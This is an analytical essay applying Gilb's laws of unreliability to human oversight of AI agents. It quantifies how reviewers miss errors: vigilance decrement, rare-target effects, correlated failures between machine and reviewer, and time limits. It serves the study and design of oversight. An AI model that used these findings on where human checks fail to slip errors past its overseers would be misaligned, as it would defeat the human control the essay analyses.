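# Gilb's laws of unreliability and how far human oversight of fast automated systems can be relied on

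## Gilb's nine laws and what they say about people

Gilb's laws of unreliability are nine maxims about why computer systems fail, published by the systems engineer Tom Gilb in the data-processing trade magazine *Datamation* in March 1975. The second law is "Any system which depends on human reliability is an unreliable system." Gilb was thinking of punched cards, tax records and identity numbers, but the law applies just as directly to human oversight, in which a person watches an automated system to catch and stop its errors. Regulators rely heavily on such oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. If Gilb's law holds without qualification, regulators are relying on an unreliable safeguard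 for the risks that are hardest to control.

Gilb was an American who had lived in Europe since 1956. He had been chief instructor at IBM Norway and president of the Norwegian Computer Society, and by 1975 he was an independent consultant. The IT History Society credits him with developing software inspection and software metrics, which are numerical measures of a program's properties. He opens the article by complaining that the sciences and engineering disciplines have laws and measuring instruments, while computing has hardly any and its people are too busy producing to develop them. Since he was neither a researcher nor an academic, he wrote his own laws half in jest, modeled on Parkinson's Law (work expands to fill the available capacity) and the Peter Principle (people tend to rise to a position of incompetence). He also quotes Murphy's Law. He reports no data, but at the end he invites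 academically inclined readers to try to put the laws into numbers.

Mostly in paraphrase, the nine laws are these:

1. "Computers are unreliable, but humans are even more unreliable." Gilb's example is a headline about a computer that called a woman of 106 to first grade, presumably because the file had room for only two digits of her age. A corollary adds that behind every error people blame on a computer there are at least two human errors, one of them being the decision to blame the computer.
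2. A system that depends on human reliability is an unreliable one.
3. Fools and criminals both attack systems, but fools do it unpredictably and on a broader front. Gilb worried more about air traffic control and the monitoring of patients after surgery than about bank robbery, and he counted underqualified system developers among the fools, adding that most of his profession fitted the description.
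4. Systems grow by patching and become more complex, until the unreliability is intolerable.
5. The complexity of a system's self-checking tends to be in proportion to the unreliability of the system it checks.
6. The error-detection methods in a system are the key to understanding which errors it cannot handle.
7. Undetectable errors are infinite in variety, while detectable errors are limited by definition.
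8. All real programs contain errors until someone proves otherwise, which Gilb took to be impossible (too pessimistically, as later program proofs showed).
9. Investment in reliability increases until it exceeds the probable cost of errors, or until somebody insists on getting some useful work done.

Many readers meet the laws in a shorter form. *Murphy's Laws and Other Observations*, an undated collection, keeps four of the nine and renumbers them. Freedman (2021), in *21 "laws" for computer users*, keeps three, the last of which combines the seventh and ninth. A list on the programmers' website CodeProject replaces the first law with the corollary. Someone who cites "Gilb's third law" therefore usually means the seventh, on undetectable errors, as in the 1990s joke file in Ask Leo!'s *Laws of Computing*. None of these versions includes the actual third law, on fools.

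Abridged versions of the laws are widespread (the IT History Society counted more than 22,000 Google hits for the laws). They omit the parts that matter most for oversight, which are the fifth and sixth laws, both about checking, and the commentary Gilb wrote under each law. Gilb meant the second law as a criticism of designers, but without his commentary it reads as an insult to operators.

### What Gilb wrote under the second law

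In his commentary on the second law, Gilb calls people's reliability the weakest part of any system, but he allows that their common sense may be among its strengths. He does not develop this concession, but it changes the law a good deal. Reliability in his sense means doing the same thing correctly every time, while common sense means seeing that a result is absurd. A clerk who mistypes one record in a hundred is unreliable, but would still know at a glance that a woman of 106 does not belong in first grade. This is a problem for oversight, which needs both. The overseer, whose task is to catch and stop the machine's errors, has to look with perfect regularity at output that is nearly always fine, and then use common sense on the rare occasion when it is not.

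Gilb writes that designers who gave no thought to human unreliability often blame the "human element" when their systems fail. He thinks this misplaces the fault, because foreseeing the worst case is the designer's job. Designers have to live with a world that is full of fools, at least as they see it, so they cannot design a system for an ideal person. He especially criticizes the slogan "garbage in, garbage out", which he thinks manufacturers, managers and designers had used for years to avoid responsibility for their own faults.

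Gilb was also an optimist. He says the computer gives designers a tool flexible enough to compensate for human weakness at a practical cost. He concludes that no system should be designed to depend on people being reliable, and adds, "It is not necessary." His whole argument depends on that last remark, which is an empirical claim. It was plausible for keyed data in 1975, because a program can check that a date exists or that an account number belongs to a customer. It is much less obvious that a program can check whether another program's unusual action was a good idea.

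### Three readings of one sentence

People who quote the second law tend to slide between three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that people err. Nobody disputes it, but it settles little by itself because machines err too. Gilb's first law ranks people below computers in reliability, but that ranking only makes sense for a particular task. People are worse than computers at adding a column of figures, but in 1975 they were far better at reading a letter of complaint. Even for the same person doing the same task, the error rate depends on working conditions. Gerald Weinberg, who co-wrote *Humanized Input* (1977) with Gilb, later made this point in a satirical guide to designing bad forms. One of its tips is to ask for a ten-digit telephone number and forbid hyphens, so that fewer people copy it correctly. Another is to pad the number with leading zeros.

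A second claim, the weakest-link view that a system cannot be better than its human part, is true when the person's errors pass straight into the result, but it is false as a general statement about human checks. If a clerk keying in data types the wrong amount, the wrong amount goes into the file. When a person oversees a machine, harm occurs only if the machine makes an error and the person fails to catch it. An overseer who catches only three errors in four performs poorly by any engineering standard, but still reduces the machine's uncaught errors to a quarter of what they would otherwise be.

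It can become true again if the overseer adds errors by stopping correct actions, or if the builders release a machine that errs more often than they would otherwise accept because someone will be watching it. The system then does depend on human reliability, in the sense that its risk is tolerable only if the person performs well. One can calculate how much protection a fallible check gives and how that figure changes when two checks tend to fail together.

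Gilb concludes that designers should not rely on people where they can avoid it. Murphy's Law began as a similar principle of defensive design, according to the entry *Murphy's Law* in a glossary of programmers' slang, which traces it to Edward Murphy, an engineer on the US Air Force's rocket-sled tests of 1949. The original version was that if there are several ways to do something and one of them ends in catastrophe, someone will do it that way. A designer who follows this principle makes a two-pin plug asymmetrical, so that it goes in only one way, instead of making it symmetrical and printing "this way up" on it.

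Error rates alone cannot confirm or refute a rule of this kind. A designer who accepts that people miss a tenth of all errors still has to ask what the alternatives are, what they cost and which errors they miss. There is an excellent alternative for the plug, but there may be none for a great many decisions. In those cases, the rule amounts only to advice to make the person's task as easy as possible and to limit the damage when the person fails.

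### The laws about checking

A person assigned to catch a machine's errors is an error-detection component, and four of the other laws concern such components.

Gilb's main example for the fifth law is a data-processing department of his day. One person originates a record, another codes it, and a third checks the coding. They are followed by a puncher, a verifier, a test run, a corrector, a verifier of the corrections and a checker of the output. Gilb sees this long procedure as evidence of bad system design, since only the originator should be necessary. He thinks a reliable system would have little need of checks but would carefully include some anyway. He warns buyers, however, that a supplier who stresses the checks probably needed them. The same warning applies when a company announces that a human reviews everything its AI system does. The review may well help, but it is not evidence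 that the system is reliable.

Gilb illustrates the sixth law with the parity bit, an extra binary digit that the hardware sets so that the number of ones in a word of memory is always even (or always odd). If one digit flips, the count is wrong and the machine reports an error. If two digits flip, the count is right again and the corrupted word passes the check. Anyone who understands the method therefore also knows exactly which errors it misses. Gilb found that a surprising number of computer people believed a single parity bit per word caught every machine error. If they were right, he remarked, about ten of the eleven or so checking bits in each word of an IBM 370 were wasted, and the owner should insist on using them for storage.

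Human checks have similar blind spots, which depend largely on what the person is shown. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about people who supervise AI systems. A user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. Showing every command removes that blind spot but creates another, because the person may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

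Under the seventh law, Gilb explains that every error someone can define is "detectable" in theory, but a given system can detect only the errors that somebody has decided to spend money and effort on detecting. Complete protection would take longer than a lifetime to build, so designers should list the likeliest causes of trouble, weigh them against the cost of catching them, and work down the list until the next item isn't worth catching.

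That stopping point is the optimum behind the ninth law. Below it an organisation pays too much for errors, and above it too much for preventing them. Gilb says engineers would have to measure reliability to within about one percent, probably better, to find it, and they had practically no ability to do so. Instead they duplicated or triplicated equipment and hoped, which he called the shotgun method. The same criticism applies to much current talk of keeping a human involved, which seldom includes any figure for how many errors the human catches.

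### The overseer's task

Such figures require terms with fixed meanings. An example from *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all of them. The head of a research group lets an AI agent manage her e-mail. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as files, commands and websites. This one sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour.

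She can supervise it in two ways. If no reply leaves until she has approved it, she is a *human in the loop*. If the agent sends replies by itself while she watches and can intervene, for instance during the minute each reply waits in the outbox, she is a *human on the loop*. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. They argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between the two, although an influential scale of automation levels places them side by side, as if the machine merely had slightly more authority in the second. The difference matters for safety because if the researcher falls asleep at her desk, no replies go out in the first case, while all of them do in the second.

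The gate also has a weakness, since a person can open it without looking. People who argued about robotic weapons saw this early. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguishes weapons that fire only on a human command from weapons that a human operator can override, and it classes the second kind as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that it is nominal. It also cites a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who supported such weapons but still held that oversight fails if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp".

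Usage is looser elsewhere. In the defence debate, DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, uses "in the loop" to mean some degree of direct human involvement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends it to people who label data or give feedback. It also points out that AI agents now ask their users for approval as they go, so the user and the overseer are often the same person, as in the e-mail case. The researcher in that case wanted to spend less time on e-mail, not to take on a monitoring job.

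She can make two kinds of mistake. A *miss* is letting a bad message through, such as the agent's draft answer to a journalist that gives away an unpublished result. A *false alarm* is stopping a good one, such as a refusal of a conference invitation. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify intervening. An overseer who demands little evidence will have few misses but many false alarms. One who stops every message will never have a miss, so a detection rate on its own is almost useless for judging an overseer.

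*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured this trade-off using language models as overseers, but the arithmetic would be the same for people. Given 1,000 pieces of work, half of them flawed, overseers who saw only the work would miss 7 flawed items (1.4%) and raise false alarms on 195 good ones (39%). With a detailed record of the steps behind each piece of work, they would miss none but raise 300 false alarms (60%). If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the record makes oversight worse, because total errors rise from 202 to 300. Gilb's optimum therefore applies to the check itself. The record prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth using only when a miss does more than fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easily true for a nuclear plant, but often not for routine correspondence.

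To stop the letter to the journalist, the researcher has to do four things. She must *notice* it among the dozens of messages that hour. She must *judge* that it is wrong, which requires knowing that the result is unpublished. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) stresses that assessment requires judgment at least partly independent of the system. She would not get that from the agent's own summary of the letter. She must *act in time*, before the letter's minute in the outbox is over. And she must *carry out* the intervention, which means finding the right button, having the authority to press it, and perhaps writing the letter herself.

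Gaube and colleagues divide the process similarly, into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They treat time as one condition among several. Time deserves its own step, because a correct decision that comes too late is still a miss, and because the machine can be too fast for a person who does everything else well. The *time budget* is the time between the first detectable sign of an error and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm.

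The overseer's own condition affects all four steps. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A designer can largely supply power over the system and access to the relevant facts, but self-control and the right intentions are harder to provide. A tired researcher with a full inbox may have all the controls she needs and still not want to read another draft. Organisations can make this worse, and Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

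A failure at any of the four steps puts the same letter on the journalist's screen, but the remedies differ and can conflict. Showing the researcher the full text of each reply improves her judgment but uses up the minute she has. A longer delay in the outbox gives her time to think but lengthens the queue she has to watch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore recommends that evaluators measure detection, the quality of interventions, the time they take, the mental load and the recovery afterwards, rather than only confirm that an approval button exists.

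All four steps also assume that there is a particular action to stop. Baum and colleagues doubt that this is always true of AI agents, because an agent takes many small actions that may each have low stakes but can have a severe combined effect. Suppose the e-mail agent declines nearly every meeting request from the group's students over a term. Each refusal is reasonable given how full the calendar was that week, so even a researcher with perfect attention, unlimited time and a working stop button would have approved every one.

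## Calculating the reliability of a system with a human check

Gilb invited readers to put his laws into numbers. Reliability engineers already had the formulas for the second law. They describe a system by the probability that each component works and how the components combine.

Suppose a machine does its part correctly with probability Rm, a person does theirs with probability Rh, and the result is right only if both succeed. Engineers call this a series system. If the two fail independently of each other, the reliability of the whole is

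R = Rm × Rh

When a result is right only if both the machine and the person are right, a machine that is right 999 times in 1,000 and a person who is right 99 times in 100 get 98.9% of results right, provided their failures are independent. A perfect machine would raise that only to 99%. Even if the failures are not independent, the system can never be more reliable than the person, because it succeeds only when the person does. The same kind of calculation applies to Gilb's data-processing department wherever people do the work instead of checking it. If ten people in a row each handle 99 records in 100 correctly, only about 90% of the records come out right.

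For a person who only checks the machine, harm takes both an error and a miss, so the formula is different:

chance of harm = p × m

Here p is the machine's error rate and m is the chance of a miss given that the machine has erred. Safety engineers would call m the check's probability of failure on demand. Since m is at most 1, the chance of harm is at most p. Even an overseer who misses 90% of errors removes a tenth of the harm.

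A person who must approve each action of a machine is in series with it for getting work done, because nothing useful happens without their approval, but is also a second barrier against harm. Suppose the machine errs once in 1,000 actions, and the overseer misses 10% of the errors and wrongly stops 1% of the good actions. Correctly completed actions then fall from 99.9% to 98.9%, while harmful ones fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The weakest-link version of Gilb's law therefore holds for completing the work but not for preventing harm, even though the same person is involved in both.

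### When a check does more good than harm

Whether that trade is worth making depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let H be the harm done by one uncaught error, C the cost of one false alarm, L the cost of looking at one action, and f the share of good actions that the overseer wrongly stops. Without the check, the expected loss per action is pH. With the check, it is pmH + (1 − p)fC + L. The check is worth having when

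p(1 − m)H > (1 − p)fC + L

The left side is the harm the overseer prevents, and the right side is the price of preventing it.

At the rates above, a machine that takes 10,000 actions a day takes 10 harmful ones. The overseer catches 9 of them and raises about 100 false alarms. If review took no time, the check would be worthwhile once a harmful action did more than about eleven times as much damage as a false alarm. But at thirty seconds an action, the review takes 83 hours, which is the working day of ten people, or about nine hours for each harmful action caught.

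The same check is harder to justify when the machine is more reliable. If the machine errs once in 10,000 actions, the overseers catch 0.9 errors a day but still raise 100 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of their interventions is correct. A harmful action then has to do 111 times as much damage as a false alarm before the check does more good than harm.

The calculation also assumes that the builders do not release a worse machine because someone will be watching it. If they release one that errs ten times as often, an overseer who misses 10% of the errors only reduces the harm to what the better machine would have caused with no overseer.

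An average miss rate can mislead here too. An overseer who catches nine trivial errors but misses one disastrous error has a miss rate of 10%, the same as one who catches the disastrous error but misses one of the nine trivial ones. When errors differ greatly in harm, the calculation must be done separately for each class of error, using a miss rate for that class.

### Where the error rates come from

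Nuclear engineers have tried longest to estimate such rates. Their discipline, human reliability analysis (HRA), uses human error probabilities. A human error probability is the number of errors people make in a task divided by the number of opportunities for error. A large US study of reactor accidents included such estimates in 1975, the year of Gilb's article. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) expanded them into a general method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

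The method is called THERP, for Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. An analyst breaks a job into steps and draws a tree that branches into success and failure at each step. The analyst takes an error probability for each branch from a table and adjusts it for conditions such as stress or badly labelled controls. The analyst then estimates how likely it is that someone will notice the error and correct it, and multiplies the probabilities along the branches. The tables drew on plant records, simulators, military data, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks and expert opinion. Swain and Guttmann made the modest claim that the probabilities were adequate for comparing different equipment and procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons among plants.

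HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams introduced in the mid-1980s, is quicker. The analyst picks one of a few generic tasks, each with a base error rate, and multiplies that rate to account for conditions that make errors more likely. A severe shortage of time multiplies the rate by up to 11, and an unfamiliar situation by up to 17. The analyst judges how much of each full effect applies. A simple task done with scant attention, for example, has a base rate of 0.09. If a fifth of the full time-shortage effect applies, the multiplier is 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.2 = 3, and the error probability becomes 0.27.

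SPAR-H, which Gertman and colleagues wrote for the NRC in 2005, is even simpler. It has one base error rate for working out what is wrong and another for carrying out an action, and it adjusts these rates with multipliers for eight conditions, including time, stress and experience.

| Task | Method | Human error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Simple action, such as pressing a button, in normal conditions | SPAR-H | 0.001 |
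| Diagnosis in normal conditions | SPAR-H | 0.01 |
| Routine, highly practised, rapid task needing little skill | HEART | 0.02 |
| Simple task done rapidly or with scant attention | HEART | 0.09 |
| Checking someone else's routine work with written materials | THERP | 0.1 |
| Diagnosis under extreme stress by an experienced operator | THERP | 0.25 |
| Totally unfamiliar task done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | HEART | 0.55 |

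The last figure is 550 times the first, so Gilb's law can't refer to a single human error rate. For checking, the finished 1983 edition of the THERP handbook gives a miss rate of 10% with written materials and 20% without them. The rate falls to 1% only for checks that involve the person actively, such as taking a measurement. These rates describe people checking other people's work at a human pace, so 10% is a reasonable starting assumption for someone reviewing a fast machine, and may well be too low. Safety standards for process plants are about as cautious, and generally credit an operator's response to an alarm with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk.

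With more recent methods, analysts examine in more detail how an action fails. In IDHEAS-ECA, from the NRC, they divide a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, which is close to the overseer's sequence of noticing, judging and intervening. It is harder to improve the data than the categories, because researchers need about 10,000 attempts to observe even ten errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

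Programmes such as HuREX and SACADA collect data from full-scale control-room simulators. Idaho National Laboratory's SHEEP programme supplements these with data from simplified simulators, and has recorded 36 professional operators and 36 students. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) had to rely on the student records because the professionals hardly ever made a mistake on such a simple simulator.

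### How well the methods predict

Two benchmark studies have compared predictions of this kind with the behaviour of real crews. In the first, the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*, organisations from ten countries applied thirteen methods to simulated reactor accidents. Researchers compared the results with the performance of licensed crews in a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. The methods gave very different probabilities for the same event. Because nearly every method was applied by only one team, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts.

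The American follow-up gave most methods to at least two teams. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes how nine teams visited a US plant, watched a crew in training, interviewed the trainers and predicted how often crews would fail at particular tasks. Four crews of five licensed operators then supplied the data by working in the plant's own training simulator.

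All four crews failed the hardest task, which followed a loss of cooling and seal water to the reactor's main pumps. In an accident that combined a loss of feedwater with a ruptured steam generator tube, three of four crews failed one task and none failed another. All three crews that faced a tube rupture without complications succeeded.

Most methods put the tasks in the right order, apart from some confusion about the two hardest. The probabilities were much less reliable. Teams using the same method usually came within a factor of ten of each other, and one outlier came from a team that had misunderstood the event it was predicting. Many teams underestimated the hardest task. All the teams agreed on which task was easiest but differed widely on its probability, apparently because the field has no agreed error rate for good conditions.

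Liao and colleagues trace much of the spread to choices the methods leave to analysts, such as when to assume that a crew will correct its own error and how much time the crew will need. Small differences in time can change the estimate greatly.

With so few crews, the study gave little information about the true probabilities either. An action that half of all crews would fail still has one chance in sixteen of producing no failures in four attempts. The ranking is more useful because it supports the use Swain and Guttmann had in mind, which was to find out which of two arrangements is better. Predicting how much harm will get past an overseer requires more precise probabilities. If the miss rate could be anything from 3% to 30%, the overseer of the machine with 10 harmful actions a day could miss anywhere from about one every three days to three a day. The tendency to underestimate the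 hardest task is also a problem for oversight, because people most want an overseer for the hard cases.

### Two reviewers who fail together

An organisation that finds one harmful action a day too many may add a second reviewer. If that reviewer also misses 10% of harmful actions, independently of the first, an average of one gets through every ten days. The benefit is smaller if the second reviewer is more likely to miss the actions that the first missed.

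THERP has five levels of dependence. In the formulas below, k is the second reviewer's miss rate when working independently, here 0.1. Each formula gives the second reviewer's miss rate on errors that the first reviewer missed.

| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer's miss rate | Harmful actions getting through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
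| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under high dependence, adding a second reviewer reduces harmful actions from 1 to 0.55 a day. A better second reviewer hardly helps, since even one who would miss only 1% when working alone still leaves 0.505 a day. Yang and Park show why by rewriting all five formulas as one, a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence and k is the second reviewer's miss rate when working alone. It is as if the second reviewer repeated the first one's failure with probability a and did an independent check the rest of the time. The second reviewer's miss rate can therefore never fall below a, which is 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. Analysts choose the level by considering how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. Two reviewers who read the same summary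 on the same screen within a minute of each other would rank high on all three.

Yang and Park point out that the handbook gives no documented basis for the percentages and recommends revising them when data become available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. To estimate a from data, Yang and Park counted how often students who had failed one action while raising a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power also failed a later one, and compared this with an assumed base rate of 0.001.

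Their eight example pairs gave degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. Six of the eight estimates rest on a single student who failed both actions. All eight pairs include at least one joint failure, so they could not have shown an absence of dependence. They also concern successive actions by one operator, not one person checking another. The examples give reason to distrust the old constants but do not provide new ones. The NRC has meanwhile developed a model in which analysts ask how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions, instead of looking only for shared features such as the same people or room.

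The machine and its first reviewer can fail together as well, and this affects even the simple formula p × m. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats both error rates as varying from one situation to the next. If the machine's errors and the reviewer's misses depend only on the situation, the chance that an error escapes is

average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the machine tends to err in the same situations where the reviewer misses errors. Suppose that 9,000 of the day's 10,000 actions are easy and 1,000 are hard. The machine makes 4.5 harmful errors a day on the easy ones, where the reviewer misses 5%, and 5.5 on the hard ones, where the reviewer misses 55%. Averaged over all actions, the machine still errs once in 1,000 and the reviewer still misses 10%. But 3.25 harmful actions get through each day (0.225 + 3.025) instead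 of 1.

If a company tested this reviewer with errors planted evenly across the day's work, it would measure a miss rate of 10%, but the reviewer misses 32.5% of the machine's own errors. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the second rate to the first, which is 3.25 here. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer and the machine fail independently. The ratio can be below 1 if the reviewer is strongest where the machine is weakest, and a designer who can choose the reviewer should aim for that.

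The idea comes from research on improving safety by writing several versions of the same program. Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that separately developed programs will tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson then tested 27 programs written independently to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem argues that separate management and separate budgets therefore do not make a check independent. Two companies that license the same AI model can meet a standard for organisational independence and still miss the same errors. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming their own view is not independent of it either.

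### "Humans are very reliable agents"

Error rates of 1% to 50% are hard to reconcile with everyday life, in which most people drive for decades without killing anyone. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how rarely people make fatal errors. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions (the percentage printed in the post has one nine too many). Airlines flew about 40 million flights a year before the pandemic, with only a handful of fatal crashes. If a pilot has 100 chances per flight to crash the plane, the fatal error rate is about one in a billion. The post suggested that self-driving cars were progressing slowly at the time because researchers were measuring average performance, whereas a car has to match people's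 worst-case performance.

Calculating an error probability requires both the death rate, which is measured, and the number of opportunities for error, which is a guess. A commenter called ArthurB replied that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile. ArthurB said they make many more decisions than that, and the next decision can correct most of the wrong ones. Another commenter, avturchin, recalled reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have the time and means to notice and correct it.

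If a driver makes a potentially fatal slip every mile but has eight independent chances to correct it, and misses each with a probability of 10%, the chance of missing all eight is 0.1 to the eighth power, or one in 100 million. That is the American death rate per mile. A person who errs constantly and checks no better than THERP's checker can therefore have an excellent safety record. Real chances to correct a slip are not independent, however, because a driver who is drunk or asleep misses all of them. ArthurB notes that the statistics include such drivers.

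Some of the credit also belongs to the engineers who designed the roads and cars, as one commenter points out. Another, romeostevensit, mentions tests in which people steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because the joystick made it easier to make an extreme movement by accident. The figure of one in 10 billion therefore measures the driver, car and road together, after a century of improvements. Gilb thought designers should deal with human weakness in this way.

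The more chances an overseer gets to catch an error, the more of this reliability carries over. An operator who adjusts a slowly filling tank can see the level respond and try again, much like a driver drifting toward the edge of a lane. A reviewer who approves a payment or the deletion of a file usually looks once, and no gradual change afterwards warns them of a mistake. Their miss rate is therefore the rate for a single look, which is nearer to one in ten than to one in 10 billion.

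### Which readings of the second law survive

People fail at some tasks once in a thousand attempts and at others more than half the time. A series of quick corrections can make even a poor performer very safe.

The claim that a system is only as reliable as its weakest link holds when the person has to do part of the work correctly, but not when the person only catches errors. If the reviewer tends to fail on the same cases as the machine, the review adds less protection, but it does not make the system less reliable.

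Gilb's design rule, that no system should depend on people being reliable, holds up best, but how strictly it applies depends on how many harmful actions can be allowed through. If one in ten is acceptable, a single decent reviewer may be enough. Suppose instead that the machine with 10 harmful actions a day must let through no more than one a year. That would take four independent reviewers who each miss 10%, or eleven if each has high dependence on the one before. Few organisations will pay eleven people to read the same 10,000 actions every day, so a designer with that target has to achieve most of the reduction without adding reviewers.

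## Noticing and judging the errors of a machine that is usually right

Someone who oversees a reliable machine rarely sees an error. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each action takes thirty seconds to review, the reviewer will see a harmful one about once in eight hours of work. Psychologists have tested people under similar conditions since the 1940s, and the miss rates they report are often well above the 10% assumed in the calculations so far.

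### Keeping watch

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the research began in 1943, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to discover why Royal Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched their screens over the Bay of Biscay, the more blips they missed.

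Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory with a clock test. A hand moves around a dial in equal steps but occasionally jumps two at once, and the observer has to report each double jump during a two-hour watch. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the military uses of this research, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, at least half of the loss usually came in the first fifteen minutes.

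The decrement depends on the task. People do worse when signals are faint or brief, and when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. A few experiments with complicated displays of 6 to 36 sources found little or no decrement over several hours, but the observers missed many signals throughout. For an overseer, the overall level of detection matters more than the decline, because losing ten points in half an hour is modest compared with some of the losses from other causes.

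Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that he could reduce or eliminate it with a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect. Makers of AI products rely mainly on urging. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that the makers tell users to double-check the output but provide almost none of the tools needed to do so.

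### Seeing less, or demanding more evidence

An observer who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them from harmless events, or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains it with two overlapping bell curves, one for signals and one for harmless events, which show how much evidence the observer gets that an event is a signal. Signals give more evidence on average, but some look harmless, and some harmless events look suspicious. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer decides to report a signal.

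If both curves have the same width, sensitivity follows from two rates that an experimenter can count:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good actions stopped)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The overseer in the earlier examples, who catches 90% of errors and stops 1% of good actions, has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6. If her sensitivity falls, she will catch fewer errors and raise more false alarms. She will also catch fewer errors if she keeps the same sensitivity but requires stronger evidence before she objects, though she will then raise fewer false alarms. A break or a clearer display might help with lost sensitivity, but it will do less for someone who sees the problem and has learned that objecting is usually a mistake.

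Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement comes from a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity. Reviews in the 1970s mostly attributed the decrement to a stricter criterion, but a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in most of them. Klein and Feltmate consider the question unsettled, partly because observers in these experiments raise so few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that an observer who starts with almost no false alarms can't have fewer later, so a stricter criterion looks the same as a loss of sensitivity.

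Klein and Feltmate also revive an explanation from the early literature, that people sometimes stop looking. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, whether or not there is a signal, so the statistics look like those of someone with a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity. An overseer who approves an action without reading it is in this state, and neither a clearer display nor a more suspicious attitude can help her judge it.

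### When errors become rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss far more targets when targets are rare, even when they are looking for them. Volunteers searched pictures somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated this result and then removed most of the effect by letting people correct their answers. Twenty young adults searched for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Ten of them could not change their answers, and they missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 31% when only 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Their miss rates were 4% and 10%, a difference too small to be statistically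 reliable in a group of ten. Many of the misses had occurred because people had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no" and noticed the tool a moment too late.

This suggests that a simple undo button could prevent many misses in fast, repetitive review, though it will not prevent all of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in later experiments with harder searches, the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. People also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look directly at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer.

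The evidence from professionals is mixed. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed the same breast cancers to specialists in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a session where it was common. But Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiological study from 2003 that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. They point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while their volunteers took less than three seconds.

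A particular kind of error can also be rare even if errors in general are not. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players inspect luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Someone who has learned to look for an AI model's usual mistakes, such as invented references, may likewise overlook a kind of mistake it has never made before.

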